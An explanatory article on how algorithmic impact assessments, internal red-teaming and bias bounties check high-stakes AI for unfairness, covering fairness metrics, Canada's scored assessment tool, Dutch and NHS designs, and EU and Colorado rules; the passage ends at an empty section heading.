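# Algorithmic impact assessments, internal red-teaming and bias bounties: how they work and whether they catch unfair AI

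## What are these three practices, and what is each meant to catch?

Algorithmic impact assessments, red-teaming and bias bounties are ways to look for unfairness and other harm in high-stakes systems, meaning AI or statistical systems that make or shape decisions on jobs, credit, housing, health, benefits, policing or migration. An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured written examination of whom a system could harm, how badly, and what the organisation will do about it. It starts before anyone uses the system. In red-teaming, testers (often employees of the company that built the system) try to make it behave harmfully, to find faults before release. A bias bounty pays people outside the organisation for showing that a system treats groups unfairly.

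A hiring screener shows how the three practices differ. Suppose a software company trains a model on the personnel records of a supermarket chain. The company that builds the system is called the developer, and the chain that uses it to make decisions about people is called the deployer. The model scores each new CV, and recruiters read only those with the highest scores. Nobody designed the model to use sex or race. It may still score women lower, because most of the past employees whom managers rated highly were men, and the model learned to favour whatever their CVs had in common.

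The chain would do its impact assessment before signing the contract. Its staff would write down what the screener is for, who applies, what happens to a good applicant with a low score, and whether a recruiter would ever see that applicant. For this they need documents from the developer, some knowledge of the job, and preferably conversations with people who apply, but they hardly need the model. They can catch mistakes in the plan. For example, "rated highly by past managers" may be a poor stand-in for "good at the job", and someone who has to write that down has a chance of noticing. They can also conclude that the chain should not buy the screener, which is much harder to do after it has paid.

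Red-teaming requires a working system. The developer's testers would have the model, probably the training data, and time to write their own test CVs. They might submit thousands of pairs that differ only in the applicant's first name and check whether the scores differ. This can expose behaviour that nobody planned or documented. It will not settle whether a supermarket should rank cashiers by CV at all, because nobody usually asks the testers that question.

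In a bounty, the company gives outsiders access to a working version of the screener, or to a copy with test data, and pays them for what they find. They normally get less access than staff, but they bring experience that staff may lack. Someone who went to school abroad, or who left work for two years to care for a parent, may think of a test that the developer's engineers would not.

People often confuse these practices with a bias audit, which is a statistical comparison of a system's results across groups, usually by an outside auditor. An auditor of the screener would take the scores of real applicants and count who got through. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021) cites a complaint by two British organisations, the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK, that auditing and impact assessment get conflated. An auditor checks how a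 system functions and whether its description is accurate, which is a narrower job than an assessor's and has better-developed methods. An audit could find no difference between groups in the screener's results without settling whether the chain should use it.

### Measuring a difference between groups

Anyone checking an AI system for unfairness needs a way to measure whether one group fares worse than another. The groups that matter most in law are protected groups, whose members share a trait on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race, sex, age or disability. Here are invented results for the screener, with 100 applicants from each of two groups. "Suitable" means the person would in fact do the job well.

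| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Selected by the screener | 50 | 35 |
| Suitable for the job | 50 | 25 |
| Suitable and selected | 40 | 20 |
| Unsuitable but selected | 10 | 15 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that the screener selects, which is 0.50 for Group A and 0.35 for Group B. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so for Group B it is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign. This threshold, often called the four-fifths rule, comes from guidelines on employee selection that US federal agencies adopted in 1978.

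A low impact ratio is only a warning sign, partly because it doesn't account for the number of applicants. If the screener selected 10 of 20 applicants from one group and 7 of 20 from the other, the ratio would again be 0.70. But even if both groups had the same underlying selection rate, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 40% of the time. With 100 applicants in each group, that falls to about 4%.

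The lower rows of the table make the 0.70 harder to interpret. The base rate is the share of a group that has the trait the system is trying to detect. Here the trait is suitability, and the base rate is 50% in Group A and 25% in Group B. The false positive rate is the share of people without the trait whom the system wrongly flags as having it. The screener selects 10 of the 50 unsuitable applicants in Group A and 15 of the 75 in Group B, so the false positive rate is 20% in both. It also finds 80% of the suitable applicants in each group. By these measures the screener makes mistakes equally often in both groups, and the 0.70 comes entirely from the difference in base rates.

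Whether that clears the screener depends largely on where the 25% came from. If "suitable" means "resembles people whom past managers rated well", the base rate may reflect those managers' prejudices, and equal error rates measured against it would be weak evidence of fairness. In practice, the chain also could not fill in the lower rows, because it never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done. The impact ratio is much easier to produce because selection rates require only a headcount.

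Which error matters most also depends on the use. In hiring, a false positive benefits an unsuitable applicant, while the screener harms the suitable applicants it passes over. In welfare fraud detection, a false positive means an honest claimant faces an investigation. Measures like these can conflict, so someone has to choose among them.

### What each practice borrowed, and what did not carry over

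The impact assessment comes from environmental law. Since 1970, the US National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before they go ahead with a project, such as a dam or a highway, that would significantly affect the environment. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018), Reisman, Schultz and colleagues adapted the idea to the automated systems that public agencies use for decisions. They wrote it for the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, and expanded a proposal that the institute had made to a city task force in a shorter 2018 paper with the same title.

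Under the framework, an agency would assess its existing and planned systems for effects on fairness and justice. It would tell the public about them, take comments, and give outside researchers a way to examine each system once it was running. People could challenge a poor assessment before an oversight body or in court, and the agency would repeat the assessment on a schedule, perhaps every two years. The framework's most important similarity to environmental impact statements is that the agency has to do the first assessment before it commits to a system.

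That would have mattered in New Orleans, a case Reisman and colleagues had in mind. The data company Palantir gave its analytics platform to the city's police for free, so the city council knew less about it than it would have about an ordinary purchase. Reporters eventually exposed the arrangement, and the mayor's office let the contract lapse. The framework therefore covers any automated decision system, however the agency acquired it. It also covers how people use the software. To evaluate a tool that scores defendants for risk, for example, assessors would have to examine how judges and police officers influence its inputs and interpret its outputs.

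Some of this applies poorly to the supermarket chain, because comment periods and challenges suit a public body, and a private employer doesn't have to hold a comment period. European data protection law requires private companies as well as public bodies to carry out impact assessments, but Reisman and colleagues point out that those assessments are not made public and include no built-in review by outside researchers.

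The people harmed are also harder to identify. A dam floods a particular valley, and the people who live there know they are affected, but rejected applicants are scattered and can't see each other's scores. Watkins and colleagues argue that harms from algorithms are often dispersed and hard to anticipate, and that an "impact" is only a proxy for a harm, something an institution can record and act on. In the screener's case, the harm might be a year of unanswered applications, and the impact a ratio of 0.70 on a form. Officials may end up managing the ratio and losing sight of the harm it represents.

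Researchers disagree about how well the environmental model has worked. Reisman and colleagues accept that it has not solved environmental degradation but credit it with making agencies more sensitive to environmental values. Watkins and colleagues cite more critical research, including a study of how the World Bank used environmental assessment to "greenwash" exploitative projects. The US Supreme Court held in 1989, in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*, that the Act prohibits uninformed agency action rather than unwise action, so an agency that has properly documented the damage may still go ahead. An algorithmic assessment that copies only the paperwork will have the same weakness, which is why Watkins and colleagues emphasise a "forum", a body outside the organisation that can judge the assessment and demand changes.

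Red-teaming comes from the military. In American war games during the Cold War, the red team played the Soviet side and tried to beat the American plan before a real enemy could. Companies then adopted the practice for computer security, hiring people to break into their own networks. Red teams in AI development also act as adversaries and are allowed to do damage in a safe setting.

Security testers imitate an attacker, but red-teamers looking for unfairness have no attacker to imitate, because an AI hiring screener can treat women unfairly while processing ordinary CVs. A single alarming result also proves less than it would in security. One successful break-in shows that a network can be breached, whereas one woman's oddly low score may just reflect a weak CV. Testers looking for unfairness mostly need a pattern over many cases, so their work can resemble an experiment more than a simulated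 attack.

Bias bounties copy the software bug bounty, which Netscape made famous in 1995 by offering rewards for faults in a test version of its web browser. In a bug bounty, a company publishes rules, outsiders report security holes, and the company pays more for the serious ones. In 2018 the legal scholar Amit Elazari proposed extending this to discriminatory systems in *We Need Bug Bounties for Bad Algorithms*. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage and many co-authors, recommended that AI developers run pilot bounties for bias and safety. Twitter held a public bias bounty contest in 2021.

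These proposals took the payment and the open invitation from security bug bounties, but there is often no agreed definition of an unfair outcome as there is of a security bug. If a stranger can read your private messages, that is a bug, and the company can reproduce it, rate its severity and patch it. If a bounty hunter reports that the screener has an impact ratio of 0.70 for Group B, the company could reply that the screener's error rates are equal, as in the table, and both calculations would be correct. The company has to decide what counts as unfair before it can pay anyone. A fix may also change whom the chain hires, and an engineer can't make that decision alone.

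Access is another obstacle. Anyone could download Netscape's browser and take it apart at home, but the screener sits inside the chain's recruitment system along with applicants' personal data. Outsiders can examine it only if the company builds a way for them to do so.

### One cycle: the NIST framework

An organisation could use any of these practices alone, but all three fit into the *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary scheme published in January 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency. The framework divides the work into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), "govern" means settling who is responsible for what, and it includes ways of taking in criticism from people outside the team that built or deployed the system. A bounty would fit there. "Map" is close to an impact assessment: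 staff set out the system's purpose, the people it affects and the likelihood and size of each effect, then make a first decision on whether to go ahead. "Measure" covers testing, including tests for fairness and bias, and NIST wants people other than the front-line developers to take part. NIST's *Measure*, the companion playbook's chapter on this function, suggests comparing results by race, age, gender and other traits. "Manage" means acting on the test results, and it includes another decision on whether development or deployment should proceed. The work then repeats for as long as the system is in use. If tests of the screener gave an impact ratio of 0.70, the chain would return to its written account of the screener's purpose, and would then have to retrain, restrict or drop the screener, or explain why it was keeping it.

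Organisations may pick the parts of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) that suit them, and NIST describes its actions as neither a checklist nor necessarily a sequence. Version 1.0 is still current, but NIST is revising it. According to a notice now on the framework, the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. One category under "govern" mentions diversity, equity and inclusion, so it will presumably change. The item on testing for fairness and bias may well survive, since the notice does not mention it.

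## How does an algorithmic impact assessment work?

Canada's federal government scores its algorithmic impact assessments and publishes the scoring rules and results, so outsiders can follow the whole process. A department that wants software to make or support decisions about people fills in an online questionnaire. The answers produce a score that places the system in one of four impact levels, and the level determines which safeguards the department must adopt. The current rules are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a guide last updated in May 2026. The Secretariat is the staff of the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets management rules for federal departments.

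### Canada's questionnaire, step by step

A department first completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase. It should have consulted its lawyers by then, as it must do so before it develops or buys anything. The Secretariat recommends a team whose members between them know the programme, its clients, the data and the software.

The team answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about the steps it is taking to reduce that risk, worth up to 77.

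| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project: reasons for automating, who the clients are | 10 | 22 |
| System: what it can do, who built it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm: whether anyone can explain its outputs | 9 | 15 |
| Decision: what kind of decision it affects | 1 | 8 |
| Impact: effects on rights, health, income and so on | 20 | 52 |
| Data: sources, sensitivity, personal information | 16 | 55 |
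| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Safeguards for data quality, fair procedure and privacy | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The questions about data carry slightly more weight than the questions about how the decision affects people. This has a practical advantage, because a team can check how many databases a system draws on, while its answer to "how much will this affect people's dignity?" is the opinion of people who want the system.

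The level depends on the risk score as a percentage of 169. Up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high) and anything above is Level IV (very high). Mitigation affects the result only if the department has at least 80% of the mitigation points, in which case 15% comes off its risk score before the percentage is worked out.

The team completes the questionnaire a second time before the system goes into production, to check that the answers still describe what it built. The department publishes this second version on the government's open data portal in English and French. It must then review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems at Levels III and IV.

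The duties attached to each level are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. These were the main ones before the government amended the directive in June 2025:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Notice to the people affected | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published details of the system | Notice and published details of the system |
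| Human involvement | None required | None required | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
| Approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the 2025 amendment increased transparency and made senior officials more accountable. The government's November 2024 draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, would have extended notice to Level I and required an assistant deputy minister to approve systems at Levels I and II. Under the May 2026 guide, peer review and human involvement still increase with the level.

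### One point can change the level

A hypothetical system that recommends whether to grant a disability benefit scores 95 of 169 points (56%) on the risk questions, so it starts in Level III. The department has 62 of the 77 mitigation points (80.5%), just over the threshold for a 15% deduction. The deduction lowers the risk score to 80.75, or 48% of 169, which moves the system to Level II. With 61 mitigation points (79.2%), there would be no deduction and the system would stay in Level III.

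Under the duties in the table above, that single point determines whether a human must make the final decision and whether the head of the department must approve the system. A department may be able to earn the point easily. An older version of the form gave one point for doing a privacy impact assessment and another for consulting colleagues elsewhere in the government.

Mitigation points affect the result only if a department earns at least 62 of the 77 available, and points beyond 62 make no further difference. Even reaching 62 changes the result only for systems with risk scores slightly above a boundary, at roughly 44 to 50, 86 to 100 or 128 to 150.

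There is a reasonable case for some discount, because a system with a good appeals process and a full record of its decisions is probably less dangerous than the same system without them, and a team stuck on 61 points has a reason to add one more safeguard. But the discount reduces the number of compulsory safeguards, and the ones a department has may not replace the ones it no longer needs. For example, an audit trail helps an investigator reconstruct a wrong refusal of benefits, but a human decision-maker might have prevented it. A discount that grew gradually with each point would remove the sudden jump at the threshold, but departments would still be trading one kind of protection for another.

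The rule for unknown answers is harder to defend. If the team does not know the answer to a question, the Secretariat tells it to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but it can understate the risk on risk questions, where the safest answer has the lowest score. The benefit system above would fall from 95 points to 84, and so to Level II, if its team did not know the answers to questions worth 11 points. Some data questions on the older form were worth four points each, so three unknown answers could lower the system to Level II even if it had no safeguards.

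The second assessment should correct most of this, since a team knows far more about a system once it has built it. It won't help as much when the department buys the system from a company that won't say how it trained the model. It would be safer to give unknown risks the highest score, and the department would then have a reason to press the company for an answer.

### A published assessment: employment insurance

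Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a model for reducing a backlog in employment insurance. When new information arrives about a claim, an officer has to recalculate the benefit, and about 300,000 of these cases come in each year. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department planned to close cases with a "no change" prediction so that officers could concentrate on the others.

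The model received 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points, apparently under an earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which had maximums of 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points. The risk score is therefore 24%, which is Level I, and the mitigation score of 63% is too low to reduce the risk score. Three more risk points would have put the model in Level II. The department would then have needed an expert review, a notice to claimants and an analysis of how the model affects different groups.

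Some of the answers that kept the score down look doubtful. Staff wrote that the clients were not particularly vulnerable, although many people who claim employment insurance have just lost a job. They wrote that the algorithm would not be difficult to interpret or explain, but later that the system could not produce reasons for its recommendations. They also wrote in the risk section that the model connects to other IT systems, which added four points, but earned a point in the mitigation section by writing that it uses information in a closed system with no connection to any other.

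The written explanations are weaker still. Staff answered six questions with the same two sentences, about reducing the backlog and easing the workload on officers. Two of those questions were about why the effects would be small, one for people's rights and freedoms and the other for equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy. Staff also wrote that there were no trade-offs between claimants' interests and the programme's.

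Staff wrote in the document that the model was 90% accurate at picking out unchanged claims, and that the worst case would be a claimant who was owed more money but whose claim the model put in the "no change" group. The 90% could be the share of unchanged claims that the model recognises, in which case the other 10% go to an officer unnecessarily and nobody loses money. Or it could be the share of "no change" predictions that are correct. In that case, 10,000 of every 100,000 claims closed should have stayed open, and some of those people would be underpaid. Staff did not specify which, and gave no separate figures for different groups of claimants.

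As safeguards, the department's officers would spot-check a random sample of the "no change" claims and recalculate any claim if the claimant got in touch. But a Level I system required no notice, so a claimant might not know there was anything to ask about. Staff also reported having a process for testing the data for bias, but they had not made it public, had not analysed the data by gender and other traits, and had consulted nobody outside the federal government.

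This shows how little effort a department could put into an assessment and still complete the process, though it doesn't show that the model harmed anyone. On its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* website, the Government of Canada told users that the same version of the form would take at least 35 minutes.

Officials know that the quality of assessments varies. Two of the people who run the tool said in interviews for Kaye's *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (World Privacy Forum, 2024) that assessments had improved since the early years, when IT departments often completed them alone, and that they were better when lawyers and people who knew the programme took part. Departments can get help from the Secretariat's team but don't have to. The 2025 update added more detailed questions and more room to explain the impacts, but teams can still paste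 in the same paragraph.

Publishing the assessments lets outsiders object, and even a poor one gives them something specific to challenge. By August 2024 departments had published 22 assessments, nearly half of them from the immigration department. Kaye also spoke to William Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia, who uses these documents as his main public source on the systems that sort his clients' applications. Tao criticizes the process but reads the assessments closely.

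### Designs without a score

Other assessments leave the conclusion to people's judgement. The table compares Canada's tool with four of them: IAMA, a guided discussion used by Dutch public bodies; an assessment designed for companies that want medical scans from Britain's National Health Service (NHS); Microsoft's internal template; and the international standard ISO/IEC 42005.

| Design | Who fills it in | Who reads it | What can stop the project |
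|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's tool | The department that will use the system | Expert reviewers from Level II upwards; the public | An official who refuses approval, at the higher levels |
| Dutch IAMA | A mixed team of four to seven people | The responsible official or politician | That person's decision |
| NHS imaging design | The company or researcher who wants the scans | Patients, a data access committee, the public | The committee, by refusing the data |
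| Microsoft's template | The product team | Reviewers inside the company | Those reviewers |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | Whoever the organisation chooses | Only the organisation's own rules |

The Dutch design is the furthest from Canada's. Utrecht University developed IAMA for the Dutch interior ministry in 2021. The second version, *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026), also covers the assessment that Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires. IAMA does not use points. The team meets in person under a discussion leader and must include a project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer. Gerards and colleagues suggest two two-hour sessions, followed by time for the lawyer to research the rights at stake and a final hour together.

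The team first discusses why anyone wants the algorithm: what problem it should solve, which public values it might help or damage, who is ultimately responsible, and how the organisation would stop using it. It turns to the data and the model only after discussing these questions. It then has to choose a measure of quality, justify the choice, decide what result would be good enough, and describe what happens to people when the algorithm is wrong. A team that had answered these questions for the employment insurance model would have had to settle what the 90% meant.

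Next the team discusses how staff will use the output, and then fundamental rights. In the first version, available in English as the Government of the Netherlands' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022), the team considers which rights the algorithm infringes, how seriously, and whether the infringement is justified. If the balance is negative, the team looks for changes or alternatives and repeats the process. Finally, the team writes advice on whether to use the algorithm and under what conditions. The responsible official or politician can then approve the advice, and must decide whether to accept any remaining risks.

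So a Dutch team can conclude that a project shouldn't go ahead, while no score on the Canadian form amounts to that. But the conclusion is only advice, and a minister could go ahead anyway, with the objections on file. The clearest barrier is legal, because the team has to end the project if the EU AI Act prohibits the practice.

IAMA also depends on knowing what is inside the system. Gerards and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem with generative AI, because the deployer almost always uses a model that another company trained and usually can't find out what data went into it or what biases it has. General-purpose systems are also difficult to assess because the discussion needs a clearly defined purpose.

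Dutch officials tried the first version of the tool, called FRAIA in English, at 15 government organisations, and *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reported the lessons. According to PrivacyWeb's *IAMA nuttig hulpmiddel voor gesprek over mensenrechten*, participants often left with a good impression even if they had arrived sceptical. They liked hearing legal, ethical and technical views together, though some found the process slow and some of the questions less relevant. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because Muis helped to write both the tool and the report, and people can enjoy a discussion that doesn't change the system.

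The NHS design has a stronger way of stopping a project. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed it in 2022 for the National Medical Imaging Platform, a planned collection of scans for training and testing medical AI. An applicant would write a first assessment, discuss it with patients and members of the public at a workshop, and revise it. A committee would then read the revised assessment before deciding whether to release the scans, and the assessment would become public. The applicant needs the scans, so it can't treat the assessment as a formality. This works only when an outside committee controls something the developer needs. That isn't true of the supermarket's hiring screener, whose developer already has its training data from the chain.

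Microsoft's template, published in 2022, is for its own product teams. A team describes the system's intended uses, the people it affects, the possible harms and the planned remedies, and company reviewers must approve the assessment before development starts. A central office gives extra scrutiny to uses that could seriously affect someone's legal position or life opportunities. This process can work well if the reviewers have real authority, but outsiders normally see only the blank form. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template*, note that Microsoft developed the template through discussions with its own staff, whereas the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed companies, researchers and assessment experts.

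ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on when to assess an AI system, whom to involve, what to record and who should approve the result. It imposes no requirements of its own, so an organisation could follow it carefully, find a serious harm and still release the system. A related standard, ISO/IEC 42001, requires organisations that follow it to assess the consequences of their AI for individuals and society, and 42005 helps them do that.

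### Experiments on templates

Researchers have produced many assessment templates but far fewer tests of them. Bogucka and colleagues cite a count of 38 assessment methods by 2021 and note that designers seldom publish evaluations of their methods.

The largest of the experiments covered here tested how well people could use a finished assessment. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) condensed a full report into a card showing a system's purpose, benefits, risks, remedies, data and accuracy, along with a way to report problems. They recruited 235 people in the United States: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public who roughly matched the population by age, sex and race. Each person read the card for one invented supermarket system and the full report for another. One system recognised customers' faces at the checkout, and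 the other read number plates in the car park. After reading each document, participants wrote a short email arguing for or against using the system.

Two of the researchers rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used. Emails based on the card averaged 3.33, and those based on the report averaged 2.12. Every group scored higher with the card, and people finished sooner. Compliance experts, for instance, took about seven and a half minutes instead of ten. Members of the public averaged 2.92 with the card, while compliance experts averaged 2.31 with the report. That comparison is rough, because the public wrote to the company using the system while the experts wrote to an ethics committee, and the raters knew which group each email came from. Still, it suggests that the format of an assessment can matter more than the reader's training.

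Seventy per cent of participants from the public preferred the card, as did 58% of developers and 58% of compliance experts. Some participants thought it gave too little information for a serious decision.

The results are a good reason to add a short summary to documents like the 20-page employment insurance assessment. They are weaker evidence of whether readers would catch a bad assessment. The researchers had already identified the risks and listed them in both documents, and the raters rewarded clear arguments that used them, so a participant could score well without noticing anything the assessors had missed.

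In an earlier study of the full report rather than the card, Bogucka and colleagues designed a template with 14 AI practitioners and 6 compliance experts, then filled it in for a real app that monitors how employees behave in meetings. Thirteen other people rated the completed report, and the average scores for its four design goals, such as completeness and suitability for different roles, ranged from 3.87 to 4.12 out of 5. They judged it more complete than a generic report the researchers wrote for comparison, but the generic report deliberately left out the system's benefits, and eight of the thirteen raters worked for the company where the template was developed. Because the raters were judging a completed document, their scores give little indication of whether the template would help a team discover a harm.

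The choice of template may affect what assessors believe. Bogucka and colleagues describe an experiment by Johnson and Heidari (2023) in which students played different roles in an organisation and worked with three templates. The template's design influenced how the students perceived the risks of AI and whom they considered responsible for possible harm. If that also holds for professionals, two honest teams could reach different conclusions about the same system because they used different templates.

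AI can now write parts of an assessment, but the evidence on this is mixed. In *AHA!*, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) had a language model and paid online workers describe possible harms for five AI systems. Together, the two sources produced 4,113 harms, a more varied list than either gave alone. Nine professionals in responsible AI then tried the method in interviews and found harms and affected groups that they believed they would have missed. But the interviews also raised the worry that teams would rely on the AI instead of thinking about harms themselves. For the employment insurance model, an AI tool could easily have produced six different paragraphs for the six questions without anyone in the department thinking harder about claimants. The professionals disagreed about whether a team should see the generated harms at the start or only after making its own list.

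## Who must assess an AI system before using it?

Whether the supermarket chain has to assess its hiring screener depends on where it operates. In California it would have to write a risk assessment before using the software. In the European Union it would not be subject to the AI Act's main assessment duty, which falls mostly on public bodies, banks and insurers. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required an annual assessment, but replaced it in May 2026, weeks before the duty was due to start. New York City requires a bias audit of hiring tools, rather than an impact assessment.

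### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. Some deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using these systems. Under the Commission's *Article 27* text, they are public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and any organisation that uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to set prices for life and health insurance. Public services include education, healthcare, social services and housing, according to the Commission's *Recital 96* text. Systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt.

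A public hospital that used the screener to hire canteen staff would therefore have to do the assessment, but the supermarket would not, even if the same people applied to both. The supermarket would probably still have to do a data protection impact assessment under EU privacy law. The developer also has duties, including checking its training data for bias, but it can't know how a particular chain's recruiters will use the scores.

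The hospital's assessment must have six parts:

| Required content | What the hospital might write |
|---|---|
| How it will use the system | The screener ranks applicants, and recruiters read the top 50 CVs |
| How long and how often | For every canteen vacancy over two years |
| Who is likely to be affected | All applicants, including people returning from a career break |
| The specific risks of harm to them | Women may score lower because of how managers rated past staff |
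| Human oversight | A recruiter reads a sample of the low-scoring CVs |
| What it will do if the harm occurs | Who can suspend the screener, and how applicants can complain |

The hospital doesn't have to compare results across groups, consult applicants or show that the benefits justify the risks. The last row covers what happens after people are harmed, so the hospital could describe a serious risk, set up a complaints address and start using the screener. The Dutch IAMA is stricter because its team must discuss whether an infringement of rights is justified.

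The duty applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or on one the developer wrote, and must update the information when something changes. Reusing an assessment saves work, but a developer's assessment is likely to be weakest on how each deployer uses the system, such as whether anyone reads the low-scoring CVs.

The deployer then sends its results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, but doesn't have to wait for approval. The Act's list of fines doesn't cover Article 27, so the penalty for skipping an assessment depends on national law.

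Public authorities must also register their use of a high-risk system in an EU database, under *Article 49* on the European Commission's site. The entry includes a summary of the assessment's findings, according to *Annex VIII* on the same site, and *Article 71*, also published there, makes most of the database public. Police, migration and border authorities file a shorter entry in a closed section, so a visa applicant will have less to read than someone applying for a housing benefit. A bank has no duty to register, so its assessment goes only to the regulator.

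### Sixteen more months

Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force. For Annex III systems, it postponed three whole sections of the Act, including the one that contains Article 27, to 2 December 2027.

The article itself changed only slightly, and the rules on who must assess, what the assessment contains and whom to notify are the same. The original text required the assessment to "complement" any overlapping data protection assessment. Under the new wording, the deployer may refer to that document or paste in the relevant parts. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises parts of the Act, must write a questionnaire that allows this, but the regulation sets no deadline for it. Cutting duplication is sensible, but the change also makes it easier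 to fill an assessment of discrimination with paragraphs about data security.

The European Union justified the delay by saying that technical standards and national regulators were not in place on time. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The bodies published one standard in October 2026, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

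This is a better argument for delaying the developers' duties than the deployers'. A hospital can work out who applies for its jobs without a technical standard. But it needs the developer's instructions for use and account of the system's risks, which developers don't have to supply until the same date. Public bodies that want to start early can use the guidance and questionnaire in *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights.

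The rules for older systems may matter more than the delay. If a high-risk system is on the market before 2 December 2027, the Act will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the same model. So a bank that adopts a credit-scoring model in 2029 could apparently skip the assessment if the developer first sold that model in November 2027 and hasn't changed its design significantly. The exemption is temporary for systems intended for public authorities, whose developers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

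A developer can also take a system out of the high-risk class by concluding that it poses no significant risk. The developer must document that conclusion and register the system, but the 2026 regulation removed the summary of the developer's reasons from the system's entry in the public register. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) wants regulators to interpret this exception narrowly and monitor how developers use it. The Commission released draft guidelines on what counts as high-risk on 19 May 2026, months after a February deadline, as Duball reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

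Organisations often can't check for racial bias because privacy law restricts their use of data on race, health and other sensitive traits. The 2026 regulation should improve assessments by allowing deployers to use such data to find and correct bias when it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, won't work. They must protect the data, share it with no one else and delete it afterwards. But the regulation doesn't require deployers to look for bias, so the permission will mainly help those who already wanted to check.

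### Colorado swaps assessments for notices

Colorado's 2024 act, Senate Bill 24-205, would have applied to public bodies and private companies, such as a supermarket, that used AI as a substantial factor in decisions on jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. The act required these deployers to assess each system at least once a year, and again within 90 days of a substantial change. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose, its data, its performance, the risk of discrimination and the steps taken against it. Deployers had to keep the assessment on file, and the attorney general could ask to see it. Most deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt if they didn't train the system on their own data.

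The act also gave deployers a reason to comply. They had a duty to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by the system, and a deployer that followed the rules could expect a court to presume it had met this duty.

Legislators first moved the act's start date from February to 30 June 2026. Then, on 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaces the act and does not require assessments. The new duties begin on 1 January 2027. Read literally, the bill leaves the old text in place until then, but legislators clearly meant to replace the assessments and are very unlikely to have wanted companies to carry them out for just six months.

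Under the new law, the supermarket must tell applicants that it uses the screener, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the screener materially influences a rejection, the supermarket has 30 days to explain the decision and the screener's role in plain language. The applicant can then ask how to correct wrong personal data, and can ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the training and authority to overturn the decision, and must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply defer to the screener.

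These rights help with some errors. If the screener misread an employment date, an applicant could find out and have it corrected. She couldn't demand a correction of her score, because the law excludes scores and predictions. She also wouldn't learn that the screener selected women less often than men. A human reviewer might overturn her rejection without anyone noticing the pattern, and the next woman would have to file her own complaint. An annual assessment might have missed the pattern too, but someone at the chain would have had to consider whether it existed.

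The law still requires developers to tell deployers about a system's intended uses, training data and known limitations, and both must keep records for three years. It exempts fraud-prevention technology, which probably excludes many systems that flag benefit claims, and it has separate arrangements for insurers and health care.

Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, a company normally gets 60 days to fix a violation first, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. The Colorado General Assembly budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs less than half of one employee's time. People can still sue under existing discrimination law, and complying with the new act is no defence. The bill also has a rule for dividing fault between developers and deployers.

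The attorney general must adopt rules on the explanations, corrections and human reviews by 1 January 2027, after taking written comments and holding at least one public hearing. The duties begin the same day, so companies may have little time to adjust to the final wording. The rules matter most for the meaning of "commercially reasonable". If a chain can refuse reviews because it rejects thousands of people, the right to a review will be weakest where the screener screens the most people.

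### The argument over costs

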